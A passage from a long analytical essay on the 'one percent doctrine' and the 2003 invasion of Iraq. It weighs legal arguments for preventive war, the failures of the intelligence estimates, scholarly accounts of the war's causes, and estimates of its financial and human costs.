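Friedman has a more useful explanation for this than hypocrisy. He argues that people mostly disagree about which risks to accept, not about how much risk to accept. Hawks who want troops in South Korea because of a small chance of war there are accepting the risk of not having those troops somewhere else. If he is right, people often use talk of precaution to justify choices they have already made for other reasons, which makes it harder to say that the reasoning in the 2002 strategy caused anything. Stern and Wiener consider a version of this worry and reply that critics of environmental precaution say the same, for example that food-safety bans are disguised trade protection. Their reply defends the analogy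 but doesn't explain why the decision-makers acted as they did.

### Runciman on Blair

The political theorist David Runciman (2004), in *The Precautionary Principle*, took the Sedgefield speech seriously as an argument about risk, which he thought almost nobody else had done. He read Blair as arguing that the consequences would be far worse if the war's opponents were wrong about Saddam than if Blair was. That is why Blair could treat the missing weapons as irrelevant.

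Runciman mainly objects that such an argument "can be used to justify anything", and he connects this point with Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle. Blair urged his audience to take precautions against disaster, but said in the same speech that this was "not a time to err on the side of caution". Runciman also questioned Blair's description of the terrorist threat as "existential". An asteroid ten miles wide would threaten human existence, and might deserve its own category. Terrorism threatens people's prosperity, security and way of life, and governments can compare that damage with the damage they would do by trying to prevent it.

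Runciman was sharpest about an example that Blair had offered in his own defence. During the war, intelligence had warned of a major attack on Heathrow airport, and Blair put more police there. No attack came, and Blair still didn't know whether the warning had been accurate. If a government ignored a warning that proved right, he asked, "how forgiving will people be?" Runciman pointed out that this is a worst-case scenario for politicians, and it is hard to reconcile with Blair's claim to be acting regardless of the political consequences. Extra police at an airport are also fairly cheap, so they can pass the ordinary test at a probability far too low to justify a war.

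Runciman thought there was a better case for the war. Nobody could say whether al-Qaeda was more likely to get a bomb from Iraq, North Korea or Pakistan, but a government could be fairly confident that fighting Iraq would be less dangerous than fighting either of the others, and less dangerous then than ten years later. Blair apparently said something like this in private, answering "Because we can" when asked why Saddam was the target.

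According to Runciman, he couldn't say it in public because he would have had to show that he had weighed all the risks, including a bad aftermath and an increase in terrorism. There was little sign of such planning. He would also have had to admit in advance that he might be wrong, and to put a value on lives.

I find the comparative case less convincing than Runciman does. It bases the choice of target on how easy the war would be and leaves out how much danger the war would remove. Cheney's remark was about Pakistani scientists. If a terrorist bomb was much more likely to come from Pakistan, an easier war in Iraq would have done little to prevent it.

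### The law on striking first

International lawyers had long recognised a narrow right to strike first. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that such an act counts as self-defence only if the need is "instant, overwhelming and leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation" and the force is not unreasonable or excessive. Preventive war fails this test almost by definition, because a government that has debated a war for months has had time to deliberate.

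The UN Charter seems even stricter. Countries may not use force against each other unless the Security Council authorises it or they are acting in self-defence, a right that Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether this leaves room for Webster's exception. Mary Ellen O'Connell (2002) argued in *The Myth of Preemptive Self-Defense* that it does not. Others find it absurd that a country must wait for a clearly imminent attack to land. Neither view allows a country to attack without the Council's authorisation because of a threat that might develop in a few years.

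In 2002 the White House said that "we must adapt the concept of imminent threat". Jurists had usually looked for armies, navies and air forces visibly preparing to attack, and terrorists with a hidden weapon would give no such sign. This is a problem for the old test because, when an attack is imminent in the ordinary sense, a government knows that it is very likely and that time is running out to stop it. With a hidden weapon, the last chance to act may pass while the attack is still quite unlikely. But the White House did not say how much evidence would justify acting without visible preparations for an attack.

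Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, warned in September 2003 that states acting alone in this way would challenge the principles on which world peace had rested for 58 years. He set up a High-Level Panel to consider the question, as one of its members, Gareth Evans, recalls in *When is it right to fight?* The panel reported in December 2004. It accepted that a "nightmare scenario" involving terrorists and WMD might justify force before the threat was imminent, but held that only the Security Council could authorise it. If the Council refused, there would still be time for negotiation, deterrence and containment, since the threat was by definition not imminent. The panel thought the alternative too dangerous: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." It proposed five criteria for any use of force, which Stern and Wiener give in Annan's summary:

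- Is the threat serious enough to justify force at first sight?
- Is the main purpose to halt or avert that threat?
- Has every non-military option been explored and exhausted?
- Is the proposed force the minimum necessary?
- Is it clear that acting will not have worse consequences than not acting?

The third question requires a comparison with inspections, which advocates of war tend to skip, and the fifth is close to the ordinary test. The panel's argument is weakest where it assumes there would be time, because the White House was worried about weapons that give no warning. A government that believes it may lose a city is also unlikely to be stopped by a Security Council vote. A critique published by the Hoover Institution made the broader objection that the panel had ignored the incentives states respond to.

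In *Using Force* (2004), John Yoo, a law professor who had served in Bush's Justice Department, proposed that the legal test for using force should depend less on whether an attack is imminent and more on how likely it is and how much harm it would do. As Stern and Wiener describe the proposal, a government would also weigh how well the strike would work and what it would cost, which makes the test very nearly p × r × L > C + K.

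Yoo's test would permit some preventive wars that Webster's forbids. It would also rule out a war that the one percent doctrine would require, because a government applying Yoo's test has to use the actual probability of an attack. In the hypothetical example of inspections and invasion, a one percent chance of attack would be far too low to justify invading.

The government that wants to strike supplies the probability. Other countries can see tanks massing on a border, but they can't check a claim, based on secret intelligence, that the chance of an attack is one in five. There is also a practical reason for the test to consider how soon an attack might come. A later commentary in Just Security argues that the more remote a threat is, the harder it is to show that force is necessary, because a lot can happen in the meantime to reduce or remove it. Lawyers are still debating this. The programme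 for the Federalist Society's *2026 Mike Lewis Memorial Forum* (2026) lists Yoo among the speakers on whether a lower legal threshold for using force would make the world safer.

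## How much did it contribute to the invasion of Iraq?

The one percent doctrine probably made the invasion of Iraq easier to justify, but it doesn't explain why the United States attacked Iraq rather than another country. The war is also a poor example of acting on a one percent chance, because the government argued that Iraq almost certainly had WMD.

Suskind gave the doctrine a much larger role. He told The American Prospect that Cheney was in large measure running American foreign policy, and that policy debates often ended at Cheney's desk. If so, Cheney's belief in the doctrine could have been decisive in the choice to invade. But the historian Melvyn Leffler, who interviewed many of the officials for *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), puts Bush at the centre of the decision, according to a review published by the CIA (2023). On that account, the doctrine influenced the decision only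 to the extent that Bush accepted it.

### From September 11 to the invasion

- **September 11, 2001.** Al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington. Rumsfeld said the same day that the United States needed to "bomb something else" besides Afghanistan, to show that it was strong.
- **Late November 2001.** Cheney made his remark about Pakistani scientists. A military memo dated November 27 suggests that the administration had already decided on war with Iraq, though it consists of bullet points and is hard to interpret.
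- **September 2002.** The White House published its new strategy, and Saddam agreed to let UN inspectors return after almost four years.
- **October 2002.** The intelligence agencies completed a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons, and Congress authorised force.
- **November 8, 2002.** The UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441, which required Iraq to disarm but did not authorise force.
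- **February 5, 2003.** Powell presented the American case to the Security Council.
- **March 20, 2003.** The United States and its allies invaded.

The dates make it hard to trace the war back to Cheney's remark. The memo seems to show that planning for Iraq was well under way within days of the briefing on Mahmood, and the briefing was not about Iraq.

### What the agencies believed

The joint estimate of October 2002 was a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a formal summary of all the American intelligence agencies' views on a question. The White House declassified parts of it the following July. King (2003), a Republican congressman, had them printed in the Congressional Record as *Key Judgments* to defend Bush against his critics.

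The agencies sorted their main judgments by how confident analysts were in them. "Low confidence" meant that the analysts didn't really know, not that they thought something unlikely.

| Confidence | What the agencies judged |
| --- | --- |
| High | Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and missiles that broke UN limits. It was continuing its weapons programmes and expanding some of them. The agencies were failing to detect parts of these programmes. |
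| Moderate | Iraq had no nuclear weapon and not enough material for one, but would probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009. |
| Low | Whether Saddam would secretly attack the United States at home. Whether, in desperation, he would share chemical or biological weapons with al-Qaeda. |

Some agencies dissented. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence "inadequate" to show that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and called reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The Energy Department thought that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, but that the aluminium tubes it was trying to buy were probably not part of it. The head of Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq had designed its small new drone mainly to spread chemical or biological agents. In the declassified text, nobody disputed that Iraq had such agents.

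The version given to the public was firmer than the classified estimate. The CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), released in the same week as the estimate, begins by stating that Iraq "has continued" its weapons programmes. In the classified text, the same sentence starts with "We judge that". The Parliament of Australia later printed the declassified estimate and underlined all the wording missing from the public version.

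The agencies were wrong about almost everything except the missiles. Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, led the commission that Bush appointed to find out why. In *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of their report, Silberman and Robb (2005) list the main judgments and add, "These assessments were all wrong." They relied on the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion and published its main report under Charles Duelfer in 2004. The group found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991, no stocks of biological agents and no substantial stocks of chemical weapons. It also concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

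Other reviews came to similar conclusions about the evidence. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of the estimate's major judgments overstated the underlying reporting or lacked support in it. Lord Butler's review of British intelligence, published the same month, found that the government's public dossier had gone to, but not beyond, the outer limits of the intelligence. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry concluded in 2016 that British ministers had presented the threat with more certainty than the intelligence justified.

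### Did the doctrine cause the intelligence failure?

The analysts' mistakes look at first like Cheney's rule at work. According to Silberman and Robb, the analysts began with a reasonable hypothesis, that a government which had hidden weapons before was probably hiding them again. Over time they came to presume this was true and to require evidence that Iraq did *not* have WMD. They dismissed Iraq's explanation that its aluminium tubes were for rockets as a cover story, although the tubes had the same dimensions and material as rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Almost all their information about mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

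But the presumption was older than the doctrine. In November 1990 the agencies thought Iraq probably couldn't build a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered it had been much closer, and they were determined not to miss a secret programme again. In December 2000, nine months before September 11, they titled their last full joint assessment before the estimate *Iraq: Steadily Pursuing WMD Capabilities*. Other countries' intelligence services also believed Iraq had WMD.

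Silberman and Robb also found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, and blamed poor intelligence collection and careless analysis instead. Their finding covers what analysts wrote, but not how officials chose among the reports. Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, argues that the administration used intelligence mainly to gather support for a policy it already had.

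### The wrong one percent

Cheney told a veterans' convention in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" that Saddam had WMD. If he meant it, he didn't need a rule for acting on small chances. Waldron guessed in the London Review of Books that even most people who were less sure would have put the chance far above one percent. He also thought that some officials had lied about being convinced and wanted the war for other reasons, so they weren't acting on a one percent chance of weapons either.

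The doctrine is more relevant to the risk that terrorists would get the weapons. Cheney's original remark was about al-Qaeda getting help with a bomb, and the agencies were far from certain about Iraq's dealings with terrorists. They wrote that Iraq appeared to be "drawing a line short of" terrorist attacks on the United States, because it feared that being caught would give Washington a stronger reason for war. But they thought Saddam might turn to al-Qaeda if he was desperate enough, and that he would probably try to attack the American homeland if he believed an invasion was about to destroy his regime.

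This was a problem for the argument that an invasion would prevent such an attack, since the agencies expected an invasion to make one more likely. In the ordinary test, that added risk counts toward K, the harm done by the measure itself. The agencies were also describing Saddam as someone the threat of war could deter. *What Was It All About After All?* (Tunc, 2005) argues that the administration's case depended on the opposite assumption, that Saddam would act irrationally in order to harm the United States.

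Even if an official was 90 percent sure that Iraq had the weapons, the earlier one in thirty chance of terrorists getting and using them would put the chance of an attack at only 3 percent. In the example of inspections and invasion, the chance would have to be more than twice as high for invading to be better than doing nothing.

If the doctrine contributed to the invasion, it was probably by letting officials move from "Iraq has these weapons" to "we must invade" without asking how likely the steps in between were. Anonymous Liberal likewise wrote that the United States had invaded at least partly because of a small chance that Saddam would one day give a weapon to al-Qaeda.

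### Lower standards, or no interest in the answer?

The doctrine could have affected the decision to invade by lowering the amount of evidence that officials demanded. Rumsfeld came close to saying this in July 2003, when he explained that the United States had acted because "we saw the existing evidence in a new light" after September 11, not because it had dramatic new evidence about Iraqi weapons. Bush had made a similar point that January, saying that his administration had been discussing "smart sanctions" on Iraq before the attacks, but that afterwards he thought containment would no longer work.

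These statements show that the standard of evidence for war fell after September 11, but not that it fell as far as one percent or that Cheney's rule was the reason. Someone who learned from the attacks that terrorists were more capable than he had thought would also reasonably see old evidence differently. It is less clear why the attacks should have changed anyone's opinion of Iraq, which had no part in them. Saddam apparently thought they would lead the Americans to see him as a possible ally against Islamic extremists.

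The doctrine could also have made doubts seem irrelevant. The political scientist Robert Jervis suspected something like this within months of the invasion. In *Understanding the Bush Doctrine* (2003), he wrote that at least some officials may have been "insensitive to the magnitude" of the possibility that Saddam would use WMD against the United States or its allies, and may have cared only that it existed. He connected this with a finding from psychology that people will give up a lot to eliminate a slight danger. When Bush announced the end of major combat, he said it was "certain" that no terrorist network would get WMD from the Iraqi regime.

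The history of the NIE seems to support Jervis. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2004) reports that the agencies wrote it because several senators asked for it in September 2002, when the country was already debating military action. The agencies had never before produced an NIE devoted to Iraq's WMD. The administration was making a public case for confronting Iraq and apparently had not felt it needed one.

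Tenet noticed that senior officials had little interest in the details of Iraq's weapons programmes. They would behave that way if they had taken Cheney's advice that the point was the response, not the analysis, but also if they wanted to invade for some other reason. Tenet favoured the second explanation, writing that he doubted WMD were "even the principal cause" of the war. He had a motive for saying so, since the CIA is less to blame for a war fought for other reasons. But he was in the room for Cheney's remark and thought it sensible, and he still did not use it to explain Iraq.

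Some officials did take doubts about the intelligence seriously. Before his speech to the Security Council, Powell was trying to remove questionable claims. The agencies had serious doubts about Curveball by then, but nobody told Powell about them.

### Fear, dominance and democracy

Scholars debating the war's causes have mostly given little attention to Cheney's rule. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) divides them into a security school, which thinks the administration mainly wanted to protect the country, and a hegemony school, which thinks it mainly wanted to preserve or extend American dominance.

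Leffler, the leading figure in the security school, argues that September 11 left Bush and his advisers frightened, angry and feeling responsible for preventing another attack. They were also confident, because the Taliban had fallen so easily. The evidence comes largely from the officials themselves. Rice wrote that she "could not have forgiven myself had there been another attack", and Bush wrote that before 2001 Saddam had been a problem America might have been able to manage. Stieb points out that officials have an obvious interest in saying they acted from fear rather than ambition.

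If Leffler is right, the same fear could have produced both Cheney's remark and the war. Frightened people tend to want to eliminate a danger even if no one has given them a rule for it.

Ahsan Butt, a political scientist in the hegemony school, argues that the September 11 attacks humiliated the United States, which then fought a "performative war" to restore its reputation for toughness. In his view, Iraq was a suitable target because it was weak, isolated and unpopular with Americans. Officials of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, told Butt that Iraq was cooperative and complained that the American government gave them little help with inspections. Saddam also reportedly offered, through intermediaries, to let thousands of American soldiers or FBI agents search the country. If the American government's main aim had been to disarm Iraq, it would presumably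 have been interested in this offer.

In *Article Review Forum 110*, Rovner (2019) introduces two reviews of Butt's article, and neither reviewer is fully convinced. Richard Hanania notes that Butt has no "smoking gun". The nearest thing he has to evidence of what Bush and Cheney believed is a journalist's account, Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine*. So the same book serves as evidence both that Cheney was obsessed with small risks and that he wanted to make an example of somebody.

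Hanania also doubts Butt's view that Al Gore, as president, would have faced the same pressure to fight. About 97 percent of Republicans in Congress voted to authorise the war, compared with 43 percent of Democrats. The other reviewer, Jeremy Pressman, thinks Butt neglects domestic politics, where pressure for a war with Iraq existed long before 2003.

There is plenty of evidence for that older pressure. In 1992, when Cheney was defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, who became Rumsfeld's deputy in 2001, oversaw a draft Pentagon plan for preventing any new rival to American power. Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld and other future officials signed open letters in the late 1990s, some of which called for Saddam's removal. Stieb describes a "regime change consensus" among politicians of both parties, who had come to see containment as failing. But the Bush administration had been in office for almost eight months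 before September 11 and had made no serious move to overthrow Saddam, so the older wish to remove him can't by itself explain the 2003 war.

Some officials also hoped to remake the Middle East. Jervis describes the administration's belief that a free Iraq would encourage democracy across the region and that more democracies would mean less terrorism. About a week after the attacks, Bush reportedly told an adviser that there was "an opportunity to restructure the world toward freedom". Hanania objects that Bush began to emphasise democracy heavily only after the war started and the case about weapons collapsed, and that senior officials took surprisingly little interest in governing Iraq. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official under Rumsfeld, has denied that spreading democracy could have justified the war without a threat to the United States (War and Decision's *Misconception 3*).

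But the two aims were not really separate for Bush. Jervis (2006), in *The Remaking of a Unipolar World*, thinks Bush and his colleagues sincerely believed that only undemocratic governments would sponsor terrorism. Anyone who believed that would see a democratic government in Baghdad as a security measure. Jervis later wrote that the fundamental cause of the invasion was the perception of an unacceptable threat from Saddam, and Stieb counts Jervis in the security school.

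Stieb suggests that the hegemony school may better explain "Why Iraq?" and the security school "Why now?" The doctrine can help answer only the second question. It might explain why officials refused in 2002 to accept a risk they had accepted in 2000, but it applies to a small chance of catastrophe from any country.

The doctrine may also have helped officials with different aims to agree. Wolfowitz later called WMD "the one issue that everyone could agree on", a remark quoted in a New York Review of Books article on how the administration chose war. According to the article, Cheney cared nothing about promoting democracy and wanted to expand American power, while Wolfowitz had long dreamed of getting rid of Saddam. An argument that needs only a small chance of disaster is convenient for such a group because new evidence is unlikely to refute it.

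### A model in which the war makes sense

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro make the strongest argument that the doctrine was a real cause of the invasion. They call the invasion the "paradigmatic application" of the one percent doctrine and argue that rational leaders could have chosen to invade.

Their model has two countries. One can invest in nuclear weapons, which are expensive and take years to develop, and the other is stronger and wants to prevent this. If the stronger country could always detect a programme, there would be no war. It would threaten to attack as soon as the weaker country started one, so the weaker country wouldn't start. War becomes possible when programmes are hard to detect. The weaker country can then hope to finish a bomb in secret, and it has no way to prove that it isn't trying. The stronger country may attack on suspicion, and sometimes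 it will attack a country that has no programme.

In the model, war becomes more likely as information gets worse, and as the harm from a successful programme grows relative to the cost of a preventive war. Debs and Monteiro argue that September 11 destroyed the administration's trust that its agencies would detect a threat in time, and made an Iraqi bomb seem more dangerous because Saddam might hand it to terrorists. The 1991 Gulf War had already led everyone to expect an easy victory.

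This explains well both the timing and how Iraq could be invaded despite being innocent. But Debs and Monteiro describe Iraq's getting a nuclear weapon as a "low probability event", whereas the agencies thought Iraq would probably have one within the decade if nobody stopped it, and the unlikely event was Iraq handing a weapon to terrorists.

The model and the doctrine are also in some tension. A leader may rationally decide to fight after applying the ordinary test, which weighs a small chance of an enormous loss against the losses a war would bring. But Debs and Monteiro say the United States acted as if the small chance were a certainty, which would mean it had stopped weighing that chance. They acknowledge that their framework can't explain why the administration thought an Iraqi bomb would matter so much, so it leaves out much of what Leffler and Butt disagree about.

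### Pakistan and North Korea

If the doctrine had been driving policy, it should also have shaped how the United States treated other countries, most obviously Pakistan. Pakistan already had nuclear weapons, and its scientists, including Mahmood, had discussed them with bin Laden. Yet the United States did not treat Pakistan's decision not to put Mahmood on trial as a reason for war.

This is weaker evidence against the doctrine than it seems. Even if Cheney had been certain that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda, he might not have wanted to invade. President Musharraf was cooperating and had the scientists in custody, and a war could have scattered Pakistan's weapons. Putting pressure on Musharraf may have been the right response whether the threat was certain or had a one percent chance of being real.

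North Korea is a stronger counterexample. It had a nuclear weapons programme and a hostile government, and it eventually built a bomb. The Bush administration refused to negotiate with it one-on-one and tried to get other countries to apply pressure. Jervis observes that leaders usually postpone action against threats that may never develop, and that Bush refused to wait in Iraq but not in North Korea. He later added that even the best controls on nuclear weapons leave room for cheating, so the only way to be sure that North Korea and Iran did not get them was to remove their rulers. A government that could not tolerate even a small risk would have had to consider removing them.

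Debs and Monteiro reply that the United States invaded Iraq and not North Korea because a preventive war against North Korea would have done far more harm. North Korea could have inflicted terrible damage on the United States and its allies with conventional weapons alone. They add that a North Korean bomb would have changed less than an Iraqi one, because the United States had few military options against North Korea anyway. This second argument doesn't address Cheney's worry, since a bomb that North Korea sold to terrorists would kill as many people as one from Iraq.

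The argument about the harm a war would do is a good one and is compatible with Cheney's words. With the figures from the earlier example, invading to stop an attack that was certain to happen would save 450,000 lives, but a Korean war that killed more people than that would still be a mistake.

But if cost kept the United States out of North Korea, then officials could weigh the cost of a war when they expected it to be high. They expected it to be low in Iraq, and Bush said the situation there could hardly get worse. The decision to invade therefore depended heavily on a forecast of how the war would go, and the one percent doctrine gives no guidance on making that forecast.

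## What did the invasion cost, and what new dangers did it create?

The invasion cost many times as much money, and led to many times as many deaths, as the Bush administration had predicted. It did little to reduce the danger from WMD because Iraq had none. It ended a murderous dictatorship, but it also seems to have made jihadist terrorism worse, as British intelligence had warned it would.

*Gambling on War*, a sceptical paper Steven Miller wrote in December 2002, fairly summarises what supporters of the war had expected. They thought Saddam's regime was brittle because it depended on fear. They expected Iraqi units to change sides or refuse to fight, and thought Iraqis might welcome the Americans as liberators. "I think Saddam's army will defeat Saddam," said Richard Perle, who headed a Pentagon advisory board. Miller granted that these hopes could prove correct, but he thought the war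 looked like a dangerous gamble once all the possible costs were considered. Baghdad fell in three weeks, roughly as supporters had hoped, but they were badly wrong about what followed.

Stern and Wiener sort a measure's consequences into reductions in the target risk, side benefits, costs, and countervailing risks. For each, they try to separate what a careful official could have known before the war from what became clear later, because a reasonable decision can still turn out badly.

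### The target risk

Before the war, an official who trusted the October 2002 intelligence estimate could expect a large benefit from disarming Iraq. Stern and Wiener accept that this benefit could have justified a war that looked cheap and safe, but they doubt that anyone in government did the analysis carefully.

Most of the invasion's benefit disappeared once searchers found no weapons. Stern and Wiener think the war may have left the risk of a WMD attack on the United States or Europe unchanged, reduced it somewhat, or increased it.

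The best remaining argument for the invasion is that it stopped Saddam from ever rebuilding his weapons programmes, which the Iraq Survey Group concluded he wanted to do once sanctions ended. How much this mattered depends on whether the existing containment policy of sanctions, inspections, no-fly zones and a naval blockade would have lasted.

Six weeks before the invasion, *Keeping Saddam Hussein in a Box* (Mearsheimer and Walt, 2003) argued that containment had worked and could continue to work. The searchers' findings support the claim that it had worked, since Iraq had destroyed its main stocks soon after the 1991 war and closed its last biological weapons plant by 1996. It is harder to judge whether containment could have continued to work. According to Miller, many advocates of war believed that other countries had lost the will to enforce the restrictions and would not recover it.

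### A murderous regime

The strongest argument for the war in hindsight is the harm Saddam did to Iraqis. In *War in Iraq versus Containment*, Davis, Murphy and Topel (2006) estimate that his regime caused the deaths of more than 500,000 Iraqis, at least 200,000 of them after the 1991 Gulf War. They expected another 10,000 to 30,000 premature deaths for each year that containment continued. They also estimate that his misrule cut real income per person by about 75 percent, so recovering even half of that loss over a generation would make Iraqis much better off.

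Davis and his two fellow economists were right that leaving Saddam in power would have led to many deaths, which opponents of the war did not always admit. But their yearly death toll combines murders by the regime with deaths from its other policies, including its refusal to comply with the UN and its spending of oil money on palaces. Governments might have prevented some of those deaths by redesigning the sanctions. The economists acknowledge that they did not consider this option, so they compared the war with containment as it stood, which may not have been the best alternative.

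They also wrote that an extended, large-scale civil war could upset their conclusion and that they could not rule one out. Their paper came out in March 2006, a few weeks after the bombing of a Shia shrine in Samarra set off such a war.

Advocates hoped that democracy would spread from Iraq to its neighbours. By 2005 some credited the war with the Palestinian elections and Syria's withdrawal from Lebanon. Sceptics thought the deaths of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and Rafiq Hariri, a former Lebanese prime minister, were more important causes. Iraq held competitive elections, but the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) says the country has suffered several waves of violence and instability since 2003.

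### Did Iraq persuade Libya to disarm?

In December 2003 Libya admitted having a nuclear weapons programme and agreed to dismantle it. Bush administration officials said the invasion of Iraq had persuaded Muammar Gaddafi to give it up. If they were right, the war ended one real weapons programme, though it was Libya's rather than Iraq's.

Others replied, Stern and Wiener report, that Gaddafi had been looking for a deal since the Clinton administration, and that a settlement connected with the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing made one possible. The timing fits both explanations. Libyan envoys approached British intelligence in March 2003, just before the invasion, but they were continuing years of bargaining over sanctions. That October, American and allied officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which made the programme much harder to hide.

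The war probably gave Gaddafi a reason to give up the programme sooner, but he wanted sanctions lifted so badly that he would probably have given it up anyway. Any deterrent effect of Libya's example on other governments also weakened in 2011, when NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that persuading Libya to disarm had been a trick to prepare for an invasion.

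### Money

The administration was reluctant to name a price for the war but seemed to expect less than $100 billion. Lawrence Lindsey, Bush's economic adviser, said publicly that the war might cost $100 billion to $200 billion, and evidently lost his job for it. Rumsfeld predicted in February 2003 that the war would last between six days and six months. In June 2005 he said the insurgency might go on for 12 years.

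The economist William Nordhaus published the best-known independent forecast in 2002. He worked out two cases, each covering a decade:

| Billions of dollars | Short, favourable war | Long, unfavourable war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fighting | 50 | 140 |
| Occupation and peacekeeping | 75 | 500 |
| Reconstruction | 30 | 105 |
| Humanitarian aid | 1 | 10 |
| Oil markets | −40 | 778 |
| Wider economy | −17 | 391 |
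| Total | 99 | 1,924 |

The negative numbers are gains, because Nordhaus thought a quick victory might lower the price of oil. In the unfavourable case, oil and the wider economy account for about 60 percent of the total. Nordhaus left out deaths and injuries, any increase in terrorism, and all the benefits of the war.

Nordhaus did not say how likely each case was, but their costs differ so much that even a small chance of the worse one matters. An official who thought there was a 90 percent chance of the short war and a 10 percent chance of the long one should have expected a cost of about 282 billion dollars, nearly three times the cost of the short war. If the chance of the long war was 25 percent, the expected cost rises to about 555 billion dollars.

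By June 2005, just over two years after the invasion, direct American spending had passed 150 billion dollars, roughly what Nordhaus had allowed for ten years in his favourable case. Oil rose to about 60 dollars a barrel, close to the 65 in his unfavourable case. If the war caused most of that rise, the increase would add at least 200 to 300 billion dollars to the war's cost. That is far from certain, because growing demand elsewhere was also pushing up the price.

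Davis and his co-authors circulated a first version of their study just before the invasion and reached the opposite conclusion from the critics. They expected the war to cost 125 billion dollars and about 35,000 lives over some 30 years, and to save more than 200,000 Iraqi lives. Stern and Wiener put a dollar value on the lives to compare this forecast with a later one by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec (2005), who examined the first two to three years of the war.

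| Estimate | Period | Costs (billions of dollars) | Benefits (billions of dollars) | Main omissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nordhaus, 2002 | 10 years | 99 to 1,924 | None estimated | Casualties, extra terrorism, all benefits |
| Davis and co-authors, 2003 | About 30 years | 262.5 | More than 1,330 | Oil and the wider economy, extra terrorism, disarming Iraq, spreading democracy |
| Wallsten and Kosec, 2005 | 2003 to 2005 | 428 | 116 | Oil and the wider economy, any change in terrorism, effects on other states |

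More than half of the benefit in the 2003 forecast comes from Iraqi lives saved. Another $250 billion comes from assuming that the war would make the United States safer from terrorism, which would lower spending on domestic security and prevent one attack like September 11. If the war made terrorism worse, that amount should be counted as a cost.

Wallsten and Kosec counted 268 billion dollars in expenses and about 32,000 deaths. The war had already cost twice as much, and killed nearly as many people, as Davis and his co-authors had expected over three decades. But 85 of the 116 billion dollars in benefits that Wallsten and Kosec estimated come from a borrowed assumption that removing Saddam saved 10,000 Iraqi lives a year, so even their pessimistic estimate depends on Iraq becoming much less deadly.

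In 2006, Davis and his co-authors revised their estimate of the war's cost to the United States to between 410 and 630 billion dollars, and argued that critics were ignoring the cost of containing Iraq instead. Containment took about 28,000 troops, 30 ships and 200 aircraft, at roughly 14.5 billion dollars a year. The present value of that spending is the annual cost divided by the sum of the discount rate and the yearly chance that the regime would end by itself. With a 2 percent discount rate and the 3 percent chance they had used in 2003, the result is 14.5 ÷ 0.05, or 290 billion dollars. Adding the risk of a later war with Iraq, or of a major terrorist attack, raised the cost of containment to between 350 and 700 billion dollars.

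Davis and colleagues were right to compare the war with its alternative, which few others tried to do. They included the dangers of containment, which raised its estimated cost. However, they omitted several dangers of war by leaving out its effects on oil prices, attitudes to the United States, other hostile states and the spread of weapons.

Later estimates of the cost were higher. Wallsten (2006), in *The Economic Cost of the Iraq War*, put the possible long-run total at one trillion dollars, five to ten times Lindsey's figure. The Costs of War project at Brown University now estimates 2.89 trillion dollars by 2050, including care for veterans and the later campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria (Army Times' *Wars in Iraq and Syria cost half a million lives, nearly $3T* (2023)). The 2006 figures discount future spending and predate the Syrian campaign, so they aren't directly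 comparable with this estimate. But even half of the 2.89 trillion dollars would be twice the top of the range for containment.

Costs of War's *The True Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars* (2026) reports that more than $8 trillion was spent or committed through 2021 on all the wars that followed September 11, including Afghanistan.

### Deaths

Nobody knows how many people died because of the invasion. The American and British militaries either did not count civilian deaths or did not disclose their counts, so researchers had to collect reports of individual deaths or survey Iraqi households.

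Iraq Body Count, a group of independent researchers that collects reports of deaths, documented between 112,017 and 122,438 civilian deaths from violence in its ten-year tally, reprinted by Common Dreams (2013). Adding combatants, and deaths not yet extracted from leaked American military logs, brought the total to about 174,000. This is best read as a minimum, because many deaths in a civil war are never reported in a newspaper or recorded by a morgue.

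Household surveys can count the missing deaths, including those of people who died because a hospital had no power or a road was too dangerous. But they extrapolate from a small number of families. The first survey in The Lancet, from 2004, estimated about 100,000 extra deaths in the first 18 months, with a margin of error from 8,000 to 194,000. A second, by Gilbert Burnham and colleagues in 2006, estimated about 655,000. That figure is probably much too high. A much larger survey by the Iraqi government and the World Health Organization then put violent deaths over almost the same period at about 151,000, roughly a quarter of the number Burnham's team had attributed to violence. The American Association for Public Opinion Research later censured Burnham for refusing to disclose details of his methods.

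The prediction that a war would save Iraqi lives now looks doubtful. A fair test compares extra deaths from all causes, because the figure of 10,000 to 30,000 deaths a year under Saddam included indirect deaths. Amy Hagopian and colleagues (2013) estimated about 405,000 extra deaths between 2003 and mid-2011, or close to 50,000 a year, but their margin of error is very wide, and its lower end is about 6,000 a year. The 2003 forecast of about 5,000 coalition deaths was nearly exact, but within ten years the Iraqi death toll was at least five times the roughly 30,000 forecast for 30 years.

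Costs of War estimates that violence in all the post-9/11 wars had killed 905,000 to 940,000 people by 2023, including at least 408,749 civilians. It estimates another 3.6 to 3.8 million indirect deaths, mostly from disease and malnutrition. The estimate of indirect deaths is much less certain, and it covers countries such as Yemen and Syria that would have had wars even without the United States.

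### The danger of cornering Saddam

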